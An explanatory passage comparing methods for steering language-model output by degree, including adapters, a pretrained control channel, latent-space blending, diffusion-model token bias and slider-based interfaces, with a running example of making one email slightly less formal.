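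The methods most similar to DIAL also take a written description. HyperSteer turns the description into a single steering vector. FLAS moves the activations in several small steps, and the user sets how long this continues. Both learned from sample answers that either expressed a concept or didn't, with nothing in between, and the effect is visible in FLAS's scores. Its weakest setting in the test already scored 0.60 for the concept, and over the upper two-thirds of its range the score rose only from 1.18 to 1.26. Training HyperSteer took 25 times as much compute as training DIAL, and training FLAS took nearly 5 times as much.

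On AxBench's overall score, which also counts fluency and answering the request, a single judge gave these results for the held-out concepts:

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| FLAS | 0.987 |
| DIAL, level 2 | 1.036 |
| Prompting | 1.060 |
| Guidance, level 2 | 1.115 |
| Prompting and DIAL, level 1 | 1.218 |

HyperSteer scored 0.934 on a different set of concepts, where prompting scored 1.091. DIAL alone is about as good as a prompt, and using both is clearly better than using either alone. But the combination is no use for making a small change, because even at level 0.5 it scored 1.35 for the concept, more than the prompt alone. If Pike wants a weaker effect than a prompt gives, she has to leave "less formal" out of the prompt and give it only to the adapter.

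Pike should keep her other requirements in the prompt. On IFEval, the set of instructions that a program can check, DIAL alone passed 53.8 per cent of the time with Gemma at level 2, against 72.8 per cent for prompting. It did worse than prompting on all six models, although its training had covered every type of instruction in the test. An exact requirement such as "use the word twice" may be hard to express as a change at one layer. Adding DIAL at level 1 to an ordinary prompt raised the pass rate on five of the six models, including Gemma, which reached 76.9 per cent. On the sixth, a Qwen model, the combination at level 2 did better than prompting on instructions about particular words but worse on instructions about the whole answer, such as its length, so Pike should check the length of her email first.

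With DIAL, the model also kept 96 to 99 per cent of its normal throughput, even on a busy server, where guidance cuts throughput by more than half. With FLAS, it kept 84 to 86 per cent.

### MANCELLE-3B: a control channel from the start

DIAL edits a model that has already learned to write from text alone. In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues released MANCELLE-3B, a 3-billion-weight model that had a control channel throughout pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They named it after La Mancelle, one of the earliest cars with a steering wheel. Shneiderman had used the steering wheel to explain direct manipulation.

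MANCELLE-3B can take the kind of text to write as a separate input, so it doesn't have to infer it from the context. One half of the network, the encoder, reads this control signal, and the other half, the decoder, reads and writes the text. Every layer of the decoder can use the encoder's output, but no information passes back to the encoder, so the text can't alter the signal.

A signal is a short list of concepts that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't contain. Castillo and colleagues needed such a list for every stretch of their training text, and another model's sparse autoencoder features gave them a way to make the lists automatically:

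1. They cut the training documents into segments of 128 tokens, as the Gemma 3 model counts them.
2. They ran each segment through Gemma 3 by itself and recorded which of 65,536 features switched on, and how strongly.
3. They had a language model discard features that were inconsistent or hard to interpret, which left 16,261.
4. They merged features with similar descriptions, and chose the groups that best covered the training text without too many switching on at once. This left 844 concept units, which represent 7,208 features.
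5. For each segment, they listed up to 48 units that were strongly present and up to 48 that were absent, and left out the rest. The number varied at random so that the model would not depend on a list of a particular length.

During training, the model predicts the tokens of each segment from the earlier text and that segment's list. The list comes from the text being predicted, so it improves the predictions and the model learns to use it. But when the next segment is easy to predict from the last one, the list adds little. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the documents at 15 per cent of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations. After such a cut, a page about gardening might continue as a page about tax, and only the list indicates the change. In a smaller version of the model, this splicing made steering at full strength about 12 per cent stronger.

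The model also learns to predict the units of the next segment, so it can supply its own signal when the user gives none. To steer the model, a program mixes the user's signal with the model's own in proportions set by the strength. At strength 0, the model uses only its own prediction, which the text can still influence, and at 6 it uses only the user's signal.

After pretraining, the researchers taught the model to hold conversations. About 29 per cent of the conversations contained answers that another model, GPT-4.1-mini, had written around an unrelated concept. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed not to change any answer that was simply right or wrong, but in 14.6 per cent of the cases where this applied, the steered answer contradicted the ordinary one. Castillo and colleagues removed those cases. The typical steered answer was also more than three times as long as the ordinary one, and they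 left that difference in. A model trained on such examples may well learn to write more when it is steered, but Pike wants her email to stay the same length.

### Steering from one sentence

Pike doesn't want to pick from 844 units by hand. One way to build a signal is to give the program examples, as with a steering vector. The tests used 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without, and compared how strongly each unit activated in the two halves.

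The other way needs only a one-sentence description of the desired text. A separate program converts this sentence and the description of each unit into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scores each unit by how closely its description matches the sentence. These scores alone are a poor substitute for the signal that examples would give. The match between the two was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers then trained a small correction on other concepts, which raised the match to 0.41 and works for new concepts without further training.

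The wording of the sentence still matters. When Castillo and colleagues tried to steer the model away from a concept by describing its absence, the model moved towards it, presumably because the description mentioned the concept. Describing the concept and reversing the signal worked much better. The description "less formal" might therefore make the email more formal. Pike would do better to describe a relaxed, friendly email, or to describe formal writing and reverse the signal.

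### What the control channel gains and costs

The closest comparison is with Pythia, an open model of about the same size. Castillo and colleagues gave it the same conversation training without the steered examples, then steered it by the usual methods. They also trained two versions further on the steered conversations. One received the concept as an instruction in the prompt, and the other received a list of concept units and levels in the style of SteerLM. The table shows each method at the setting that expressed the concept most. Quality combines fluency and how well the text answers the request, and both scores run from 0 to 2.

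| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from examples | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from one sentence | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| Pythia, difference-of-means vector | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Pythia with extra training, prompt | 1.61 | 1.35 |
| Pythia with extra training, list of levels | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.70 |
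| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.62 |

MANCELLE-3B easily beats the ordinary methods on Pythia. It does about as well as prompting Qwen and SmolLM3, which were trained on more than 20 times as much text and write better. But Pythia with extra training and a prompt beats it on both scores. Castillo and colleagues point out that this comparison favours Pythia, which received its instructions in the same form in training and in the test. Even so, a developer who only wants a model to express a concept strongly doesn't need a control channel. A stronger reason to use one is that MANCELLE-3B's steering resisted text written to cancel it better than prompting did.

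The strength setting gives less gradual control than DIAL's. With signals from examples, the concept score was 0.27 at strength 0, 0.29 at 2, 0.57 at 4 and 1.31 at 6, so raising the strength from 0 to 2 had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the encoder receives only the units at the top and bottom of the ranking, and a small increase in strength rarely changes which units those are. Each unit is also either on the list or not, so the signal can't include a small amount of it. SteerLM's levels from 0 to 9 were better suited to asking for a slight change.

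Steering at full strength can also make the model's answers false. When the model was steered towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, it said that the beef belongs to "high-risk, high-frequency trading assets". The judge rates relevance and fluency but not truth, so its ratings don't penalize this error.

The model also lost a little general ability. It correctly answered 35.0 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 38.6 per cent for Pythia and 57.0 per cent for Qwen. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to their small collection of text, which the model went through nearly ten times in training. They kept the collection small because labelling takes so much computing. It used 5 to 10 per cent of their computing budget, and they estimate that labelling enough text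 for a single pass would take about half as much computing as the pretraining, which would be very expensive for a company training a leading model.

### Who can use them, and what has to be settled first

The systems differ most in how much their makers must decide before anyone can use them:

| System | What the user sets | What the makers fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | A label | The labels, before pretraining |
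| SteerLM | A level for each attribute | The attributes, before rating answers and training |
| DIAL | Any written instruction, and a level | The layer and the range of levels, before training the adapter |
| MANCELLE-3B | A description or examples, and a strength | The 844 concept units, before pretraining |

DIAL is the most practical option for someone in Pike's position. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train an adapter, and the version for concepts took about four hours on one data-centre chip. The user can then write instructions that weren't in the adapter's training data. A company could add an adapter to a model it hosts and offer the level as a setting alongside the effort setting, since the adapter slows the model very little. Developers could then use it without access to the activations.

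Only an organisation that pretrains models can build a channel like MANCELLE-3B's. Castillo and colleagues have published the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can try it, but it would probably write a worse email than a current commercial model with a plain prompt. Developers also have to decide which controls to give users. SteerLM's attributes include toxicity, and Dong, Wang and colleagues suggest letting users adjust only some of the attributes unless they have a good reason to need the others.

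Castillo and colleagues chose a broad set of units because a developer who discovers after pretraining that a control is missing has to start again. Formality might be one of the missing controls, because they removed groups of features that switch on in almost every text, and every text has some degree of formality. When they chose concepts for the steered conversations, they also dropped descriptions of a text's surface form. The tests used concepts such as rental services and mortgages, so MANCELLE-3B might easily change the topic of Pike's email to furniture hire but be unable to make it slightly less formal.

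## Moving and blending sentences in a latent space

Lee's third wish was to drag one sentence onto another and see what lies between them. This could suit Pike better than a slider. She would write a friendly version of her email, then drag the stiff one a fifth of the way towards it. She could see how far "slightly" was and change it. FlowingData's *sentence gradients to see the space between two sentences* (2018) describes an early tool of this kind, Sentence Space, built by Robin Sloan. The user enters two sentences and gets a series that leads from one to the other.

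Such a tool needs a latent space, in which every text is a point and texts with similar meanings lie close together. It also needs a way to turn any point back into words.

### From a sentence to a point and back

An autoencoder converts a text into a point in the latent space and converts points back into text. Its first half, the encoder, compresses a text into a list of numbers, which are the point's coordinates. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers should mean. The second half, the decoder, writes a text from that list alone. During training, a program compares the decoder's text with the original and adjusts both halves to make the two texts match.

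Blending two texts is then simple arithmetic. If *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are their points and *α* is how far to go from the first to the second, the new point is

*z* = (1 − *α*) *z*<sub>1</sub> + *α* *z*<sub>2</sub>

Pike would set *α* to 0.2 and decode the result. A program can also change one attribute without using a second email. It computes a direction from informal and formal texts, as it would for a steering vector, and adds part of that direction to the point for Pike's email. This moves the single point that represents the whole text, before the decoder writes anything.

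The experiments in *investigating representations in the embedding in sonar text* show how precise such edits can be. They used SONAR, a translation model from Meta that turns a text into 1,024 numbers. Moving in the direction from "dog" to "cat" changed "dog a bit dog b" into "cat a bit cat b". A direction computed from strings with "dog" in the first position and either "dog" or "cat" in the fourth changed only the second "dog". But an attempt to replace "bit" with "apple" produced "dog a likes dog b", apparently because a verb was more likely in that position. A decoder is a language model too, and it tends to write something plausible even when the point in the latent space represents something else. If an edit went slightly wrong, Pike might get a fluent email with the wrong date in it.

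### Lee's blend of a novel and a seaside town

*Bottleneck T5* describes an autoencoder that Lee trained on English Wikipedia for experiments like these. It handles texts of up to 512 tokens, and its largest version turns each text into 2,048 numbers. The model loses some meaning even when the numbers are not edited. A sample text that began "Hi there! My name is Linus" came back as "I'm named after Linus". Lee warns that the model may do worse on conversational text, so it may be less suited to tasks such as making an email friendlier.

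In the talk *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, Lee (2023) mapped a description of *Diaspora*, a science fiction novel by Greg Egan, to a point in the latent space. From that point, the decoder reproduced most of the description, including the title. When Lee picked nearby points, the decoded text lost the title and named a different Greg.

Lee then encoded the first lines of a story set in a quiet old town by the Mediterranean. The new point took roughly its first thousand numbers from the encoding of the novel's description and the rest from the encoding of the story. The resulting texts were readable and resembled both sources in topic, tone and punctuation. They still began with a book title in quotation marks, but the novel's own title had been replaced by others, including "The Parasite" and "The Viceperia". In Pike's case, the equivalent would be an email that gives a delivery date other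 than 11 June.

Lee called this interpolation, but joining two halves gives a different point from averaging. Suppose each text is represented by only two numbers, with the novel at (0.8, 0.6) and the town at (0.6, −0.8). Joining the novel's first number to the town's second gives (0.8, −0.8), while the average is (0.7, −0.1). Lee's decoder rescales every point to a length of 1, so these become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.99, −0.14). The two points are quite far apart, yet either could reasonably be called a mixture of the two texts.

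Lee's later tool, Prism, uses sparse autoencoder features to find directions with recognisable meanings. In *Synthesizer for thought*, Lee starts with the sentence "A synthesizer produces music very differently than an acoustic instrument" and adds a feature for discussions about parenthood. The result, "A parent often produces music differently from their children", still compares ways of producing music but replaces the two instruments with a parent and their children.

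Lee reduced this kind of damage with a slower method that adds the feature, then adjusts the point in small steps to bring the other features back towards their original levels. In Lee's experience, this method was better for precise edits, such as adding a number, while plain addition was better for broad changes of topic or style. Lee judged that neither method could yet compete with prompting a larger model for general editing.

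### Why the middle can be nonsense

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) used an ordinary autoencoder to move in steps from "i went to the store to buy some groceries" to "horses are my favorite animal". One of the points in between produced "horses are to buy any animal". Ordinary training teaches the decoder to handle only the points that encode real sentences, so its output for the points between them can be anything.

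Bowman and colleagues filled the gaps with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder assigns each sentence a cloud of points, and its decoder is trained to reproduce the sentence from a random point in that cloud. Training also penalises clouds that are too small or too far from a shared central region. This packs the clouds together, so most points in the region decode to a plausible sentence, but it also makes similar sentences harder to tell apart. In most of the early training runs, the decoder made no use of the point and wrote like an ordinary language model. To prevent this, the researchers introduced the penalty gradually and removed some of the preceding words from the decoder's input.

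A sentence generated from the midpoint between two others can be fluent but lose their details. *Optimus* (2020) gives a series of sentences that starts with "the little girl plays with the toys" and ends with "there are children watching a train". The middle sentence, "the children are playing in the playground", is fluent but doesn't mention the girl, the toys or the train.

The steps can also be very uneven. In *LangVAE and LangSpace*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive" in ten steps. Each of the first six changed the sentence, and the next three changed nothing. Moving a fifth of the way towards the friendly email could therefore change the text a lot or not at all.

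Newer autoencoders lose far less when they encode and decode a text. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) describes one that reproduced 97 per cent of news articles of up to 1,024 tokens word for word, using more than 200,000 numbers for each text. But decoding a point halfway between two encoded texts mostly recombines their phrases, and usually doesn't produce a meaningful average of them.

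*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) measures the quality of the in-between texts directly. For each of 100 pairs of texts, it decodes 101 evenly spaced points between the two and uses GPT-2 to calculate perplexity, which is higher for less natural text. Training the space together with the model that generates points in it cut the peak perplexity to about a third. This tests only fluency, so the sentence about the playground would pass.

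To control content, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) trains a space to separate sentences by the roles their words play. If two sentences both use the verb "require", for example, this training makes the sentences between them in the space more likely to keep it. Similar training for dates and quantities would help Pike, whose two versions would share them.

A program can also work without a decoder by finding the closest existing sentence to each point. The one described in *Interpolated Text Embeddings* (2025) searches a collection of old books. Every result is proper English, but the midpoints are often not what a person would expect. Between the ocean and the mountains, for example, it found lines from the *Odyssey*, *Don Quixote* and other books, not sentences about fields. A company could search its old emails this way, but they probably wouldn't include one about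 these forty chairs.

### Reproducing one exact sentence

Researchers have also tested whether an ordinary language model can act as the decoder. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, reviews two such tests, from 2019 and 2022. In both, a program adds a vector to the model's internal state and adjusts the vector, but not the model's weights, to make a chosen sentence as probable as possible. The program then gives the model the vector without the sentence and compares the model's output with the original sentence.

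The 2019 test used LSTMs, an older type of network. The largest one reproduced at least 99 per cent of the tokens. The 2022 test used a small GPT-2 model and 256 passages from films, books, news and Wikipedia. The results depended on where the vector went in:

| Where the program adds the vector | BLEU (100 = identical) |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer, at every token | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, at every token | 100.0 |
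| Layer 6, at the first token only | 99.8 |
| After the last layer, at every token | 6.7 |

So one vector in a middle layer can make a frozen model write a particular sentence. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, the sentence is producible. But the search for the vector starts from the finished sentence, so Pike would need her ideal email before she could find its vector.

Recovery also doesn't show that the vectors are organised by meaning. The 2019 researchers could recover strings of up to 28 random tokens almost perfectly, so a vector can simply store a short text. Subramani accepts that this first test didn't guarantee that the vectors would be useful for anything else.

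The 2022 test found more structure. Points between two vectors decoded to a fairly smooth transition in wording and meaning, with a large cluster around each original sentence. These large clusters may explain why small edits had no effect. When the researchers added a direction for positive sentiment to "the desserts were very bland", the sentence stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty", so none of the three strengths made them only slightly less bland.

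### Models that work on the whole passage at once

A diffusion language model works on the whole text at once instead of writing from left to right. The common masked version starts with a row of blanks and predicts a token for every blank. The program keeps the most probable predictions, leaves the other positions blank, and runs the model again. Each round gives the model more text to work from, which changes its predictions for the remaining blanks. It might fill in "forty chairs" before the greeting.

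This suits guidance because a control can act on every undecided part of the email at each step, whereas an ordinary model has fixed its opening by the time it reaches the second sentence. In principle, the program could also fill in the chairs and both dates at the start and let the model write the text around them.

*DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) steers such models with a form of token bias. It counts how often each token occurs in texts that people have labelled as, say, polite, neutral or impolite, and scores how typical the token is of each label. It limits these scores to between −8 and 8, multiplies them by the steering strength, and adds them to the model's own token scores at every blank and every step. This needs no training, but the user has to be able to change the model's token scores, so it is another method for open-weight models.

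They compared it with prompting and with a steering vector on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-5 mini put in the requested category. Each test had three categories, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model and attribute | Prompt | Steering vector | DLM-SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, reading level | 34.9 | 40.5 | 56.5 |
| Dream, reading level | 30.5 | 25.6 | 65.5 |
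| LLaDA, politeness | 63.2 | 31.0 | 64.0 |
| Dream, politeness | 52.6 | 42.5 | 60.5 |

The gain over prompting was large for reading level and small for politeness. An and Han suggest that models trained on instructions can already be polite on request, whereas reading level depends on word choices throughout a text. Formality resembles both in some ways, so it is hard to guess which result would apply to Pike. The test also checked only whether the text fell in the right category, not whether the method could make small changes within one.

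At the chosen strengths, 0.7 for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream, the text remained fluent. For reading level, Dream's perplexity was 47, compared with 92 for prompting and 150 for the steering vector. LLaDA's was 43, slightly worse than the 40 for prompting.

Higher strengths put more texts in the requested category but made the writing incoherent. At a strength of 2, an attempt at politeness produced "for you please for for you for you". This is unsurprising because, at every blank, a high-scoring token's odds grow exponentially with the strength. At 0.5, a token with the top score of 8 gains 4 points, which multiplies its odds by about 55. At 2, it gains 16 points, which multiplies them by nearly 9 million. An and Han therefore used the highest strengths at which the text still made sense.

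Steering equally hard at every step may also be wasteful. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked when different attributes form in four diffusion models. In MDLM, topic was half formed after 2 per cent of the steps and sentiment after 23 per cent. In Dream, all the attributes formed in the last quarter of the steps. Zhou and colleagues steer hardest while the attribute is forming and mostly leave the other steps alone.

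Suppose an attribute forms evenly over a quarter of the steps and a push does the same damage at any step. According to their theory, pushing only during that quarter then produces twice as much change as pushing at every step, for the same total damage. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, but in seven steering tasks the timed version consistently gave a better balance between control and quality. If formality and dates settle at different times, timing the push could make Pike's email less formal with less risk to the dates.

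### Finding a direction among thousands

Lee thinks the main interface problem is the number of dimensions. A latent space has hundreds or thousands, but people struggle to navigate more than three or four, and a mouse moves in only two.

Dragging one sentence onto another avoids part of the problem, because the second sentence sets the direction. But moving one email toward another shifts it along every difference between them, including any difference in length.

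Another approach is to pick a few directions and name them. According to Every, one of Lee's early demonstrations let him vary a sentence along dimensions such as positivity and politeness. In *Seeing Like a Language Model*, Lee (2024) compares this to the ways software represents colour. Hue, saturation and brightness give a designer a single control for making a colour brighter, which amounts of red, green and blue do not. But colour needs only three numbers, while Prism found thousands of features, far too many to show as sliders.

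Many directions in a latent space may not match any existing word, so Lee suggests inventing a notation for them. This follows an image project that made an icon for each feature by applying the feature to an almost blank picture. It isn't clear what the equivalent of a blank picture would be for text.

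## Designing controls that users feel they operate directly

A screen can't fit thousands of sliders, but Pike needs only one or two controls at a time, and she has already named them in her prompt. If she asks for "less formal" and "two paragraphs", a program can turn the first phrase into a slider and the second into a counter. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this, using a technique they call Malleable Prompting.

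A slider won't necessarily feel like a steering wheel. Shneiderman's definition of direct manipulation and later experiments with language models suggest that five things help:

- a graded scale, on which a small movement makes a small change;
- an effect that appears quickly and is easy to see;
- independence, so that changing the tone leaves the dates alone;
- a way back to an earlier version;
- some sign of which control caused which words.

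### Turning a prompt into widgets

With Malleable Prompting, Pike types an ordinary prompt and clicks a button. A language model, GPT-5.3, picks out the phrases that express a preference and gives each one a suitable widget. She can also select a phrase herself and choose its widget.

| Widget | Kind of wish | Example | What the widget changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | A matter of degree | "less formal" | Token probabilities |
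| Toggle | Yes or no | "include an apology" | Token probabilities |
| Dropdown | One of several options | "for a regular customer" | The wording of the prompt |
| Stepper | A number | "two paragraphs" | The wording of the prompt |

Dropdowns and steppers are the simpler kind. If Pike clicks from two paragraphs to three, the program replaces the word in her prompt. Sliders and toggles use a form of classifier-free guidance that handles several phrases at once. For every token, the program runs the model on the bare task ("rewrite this email") and then again with each phrase added separately. It works out how much each phrase changes the log probability of every possible token, multiplies that change by the widget's setting, and adds up the results:

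log *p*<sub>new</sub>(token) = log *p*<sub>menu</sub>(token) + Σ<sub>k</sub> *a<sub>k</sub>* [log *p<sub>k</sub>*(token) − log *p*<sub>task</sub>(token)]

Here *p*<sub>task</sub> comes from the task alone, *p<sub>k</sub>* from the task with phrase *k*, and *p*<sub>menu</sub> from the task with any dropdown and stepper choices. The setting *a<sub>k</sub>* is 0 or 1 for a toggle and ranges from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5 for a slider. The program then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

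In the earlier example, "Dear", "Hello" and "Hey" had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 without an instruction, and 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 with "less formal". Suppose adding only "warm" gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. With "less formal" at 0.5 and "warm" at 1, the formula gives 0.27, 0.53 and 0.20. "Hello" is now the most likely opening, which someone who wants a warm, slightly relaxed email would probably choose.

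Unlike a steering vector, this method needs no examples, so any phrase can become a slider immediately. However, with five sliders the program needs seven runs of the model for every token, which it can do in parallel. The method also needs the full next-token distribution, so Pike would again need an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

### How even the scale is

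Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots. They controlled up to three attributes at a time, setting each to one of seven levels, and had a language model rate how strongly the text showed each attribute on a scale from 1 to 7. On a perfectly calibrated slider, the rating would rise by 1 for each level. With their method it rose by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 when they wrote the level into the prompt as a number, such as "formality: 2/7".

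A second model, acting as judge, gave similar averages, and its ratings show what happens when the user sets more than one attribute:

| Attributes set at once | Rise per level, number in the prompt | Rise per level, Malleable Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

These averages include some failures. For friendliness, the rise was 0.10 with Malleable Prompting and 0.34 with a number in the prompt. For warmth, it was 0.25 and 0.40. Both qualities are close to what Pike wants. Perhaps a chat model is already so friendly that adding the word to the prompt changes few probabilities, which leaves the slider little to amplify. The ratings are also rough, since the first judge agreed only moderately with human raters.

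A bigger problem is that the test covered a different range from the finished slider. Its seven levels corresponded to settings from −10 to 10, about 3.3 apart, with no steering at level 4. The effect stopped growing at around 3.3, so Zhang and colleagues limited the finished slider to a range of 0 to 3. All seven of its positions therefore fall between levels 4 and 5 of the test. The 0.61 result shows that the method controls intensity better than a number in the prompt does, but it doesn't show that moving Pike's slider half a notch would make half as much difference as moving it a full notch.

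*Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2024) presents a text editor modelled on drawing software, with sliders from 0 to 10 for formality, sentiment and complexity. The user can also drag a point around a colour wheel to change all three at once, or pick up the tone of one passage and brush it onto another. Of the tools discussed here, it looks most like the handle Lee wanted, but the program carries out slider changes by writing a prompt for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues modelled their numerical prompts on Textoshop's, and those prompts were poorly calibrated. GPT-4o may follow numbers better than Qwen3-8B does, but equal steps on Textoshop's sliders still may not produce equal changes in tone.

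Very fine scales may not help. *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface with buttons and checkboxes, and five of the 16 participants expected trouble telling finer settings apart. One user of Malleable Prompting dealt with this difficulty by trying the maximum first to see what the scale covered. An interface could show Pike the range by putting a sample sentence at each end of the slider.

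### Changing one thing at a time

The formula for Malleable Prompting adds up the effects of phrases as if they were independent, but they often overlap. If "friendly" makes emails stop after the first sentence as often as "less formal" does, setting both sliders to 1 has the same effect as doubling the strength of one, and the chance of stopping there rises to 37 per cent. If a model read both phrases in one prompt, the chance might not rise much above the 15 per cent that either phrase gives alone. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, raising the slider for "enthusiastic" from 0 to 3 has the side effect of lengthening a notice about a campus event from 37 words to 51, though the date stays correct.

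Drosos and colleagues saw similar interference in an interface that works only through the prompt. A language model reads the user's request and writes options to suit it, such as how detailed an explanation should be. When the user clicks one, the program adds it to the prompt and generates the whole answer again. Changing the level of expertise also changed the number of examples, and changing the complexity changed the length of the examples. In a simpler version with fixed options, one participant saw no difference between "beginner" and "intermediate" until they asked for a longer answer, and concluded that some options "nullify other options".

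*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) protects most of a text in a simpler way. The user selects a passage with the mouse and types an instruction for it. The model receives the rest of the text with a gap where the passage was, but it writes only the replacement, which the program puts in the gap. Pike could select "We regret to inform you that we must" and type "less formal". Both dates and the forty chairs are outside the selection, so they can't change.

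No steering method in the earlier sections gives her that guarantee, and this one works with any hosted model. But she has to decide which passages are too formal. If she edits only the opening, "We apologise for any inconvenience this may cause" stays stiff, and the email may sound as if two people wrote it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the selected text, where the model can still go too far.

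### Seeing the change and taking it back

A driver sees the result of steering at once, but a language model may take several seconds to respond. DirectGPT makes the selected text pulse while the user waits, so they can spot a wrong selection before the model finishes. It then highlights the changes in place. Textoshop animates changes over about a second, with deleted letters shrinking in red and new ones growing in green.

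This feedback addresses the gulf of evaluation, which is wide in a chat window. People who edited text in a replica of ChatGPT told Masson and colleagues that they had to reread everything to check for unwanted changes. One called that check "basically impossible". For the same reason, Pike would probably benefit more from highlighted changes than from a finer slider.

Users can reliably undo a change only if the interface saves the text as well as the settings, because decoding is random. If Pike moves a slider from 0.5 to 1 and back, the model writes a third email instead of restoring the first. DirectGPT has undo and redo buttons, and its users rated recovery from mistakes 2.33 points easier on a five-point scale than in the ChatGPT replica. When a Textoshop user shortens a sentence and later lengthens it, the program works from the saved original each time, so details that were lost in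 the short version can come back.

Malleable Prompting keeps every draft on a map. Drafts with the same widgets sit on one line, a new widget starts a new branch, and clicking a draft restores its prompt and settings. *Cells, Generators, and Lenses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea with 18 people, who could keep several prompts, model settings and results side by side and recombine them. The participants tried more prompts, generated more text and used more of it in their final drafts. This is good for exploring, but someone who needs a single routine email might see a map of 12 drafts as a sign that something had gone wrong.

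### Tracing words to controls

If Pike has three sliders and dislikes one word, she needs to know which slider to move. When she clicks a widget in Malleable Prompting, the program marks the words that widget made more likely in green and those it made less likely in red. For sliders and toggles, the program divides each token's probability at the current settings by its probability with only that widget set to zero. Tokens with a ratio above 1.1 turn green, and those with a ratio below 0.9 turn red.

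With "less formal" at 0.5 and no other sliders, "Hey" has a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.10 when the slider is at zero. The ratio is 2.2, so if the email opens with "Hey", the word appears in green. For "Dear", the ratio is 0.39 / 0.60 = 0.65. If the model draws "Dear" anyway, the word appears in red, and Pike can see that raising the slider would probably remove it.

To test the highlights, Zhang and colleagues kept a text fixed, moved one slider, and checked whether each token's probability changed in the direction its colour predicted. The prediction was right for 81.4 per cent of highlighted tokens and 67.2 per cent of unmarked ones, where the ratio was too close to 1 to predict much. When they moved a different slider, the colours were right only 60.8 per cent of the time, so the highlights are at least partly specific to a particular control.

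Nearly all of this accuracy comes from the green words, which were right 85.1 per cent of the time. The red words were right 58.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than the unmarked words. Pike could use the green marks as a guide but should ignore most of the red ones. Even a correct mark predicts only how likely a word is in the existing email. Once she moves the slider, the model writes a new email, which may not include that word.

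Users also disagreed about how much detail they wanted. One used the highlights to discover a conflict between two parts of a prompt, emphasising a paper's contributions and keeping to the facts. Three preferred coarser marks, and one of them said that tone depends on the whole text and not on single words. Two wanted the feature to work in reverse, so that they could select a phrase and see the widget that could change it. That design would probably suit Pike better, because she notices the words first.

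### What happened when people used these tools

Zhang and colleagues compared Malleable Prompting with an ordinary chat, using Qwen3-8B for both. Twelve people had to reproduce target texts by prompting, without editing the output. In one task, they wrote an email about a change of schedule to a colleague, then adapted it for a manager and a client. Each target text had four required properties, such as a formal style or an apologetic tone. On average, participants achieved 3.61 of the four properties with Malleable Prompting's widgets and 3.31 in the chat.

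The difference in participants' ratings was larger. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their ability to adjust and steer the text at 5.92 with the widgets and 4.00 in the chat. They rated their understanding of how changes to the prompt affected the output at 6.25 with the widgets and 3.25 in the chat. One participant who had asked the chat for something shorter said, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." Sliders accounted for about half of the 530 widgets participants made and 86 per cent of the adjustments.

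The study has limits besides its size. All 12 participants used language models every day. The chat would probably have done better with a current commercial model. The raters marked each property only as present or absent, so the 3.61 doesn't show whether anyone could make a small change in formality. Malleable Prompting combines widgets, highlights, suggestions and a map of drafts, and the study can't show which of them helped.

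Other interfaces steer the model's activations. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, gave people a slider that sets the strength of a steering vector in Gemma-2-9B. In a chat about presents, one slider ran from budget to luxury. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes an interface for sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1, intended for people with no technical training. The number of features in earlier tools had overwhelmed such users. In testing, features seemed most useful to them for building a persona for a particular job, so the designers simplified the controls and let users compare responses.

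The main comparisons with users were:

| System | What the widgets change | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectGPT | The prompt | 12 | A replica of ChatGPT | Own rating of closeness to the target: 4.84 against 3.89 out of 5 |
| Textoshop | The prompt | 12 | A text editor with a replica of ChatGPT | Own rating of success: 4.6 against 3.9 out of 5 |
| Dynamic Prompt Middleware | The prompt | 16 | Fixed options | Own rating of how well the controls worked: 6.44 against 5.81 out of 7 |
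| Malleable Prompting | The prompt and token probabilities | 12 | A chat with the same model | Required properties achieved: 3.61 against 3.31 out of 4 |
| Steerable Chatbots (slider) | Activations | 14 | A chat with the same model | Correlation between a person's stated preference and the output: 0.46 against 0.11 |

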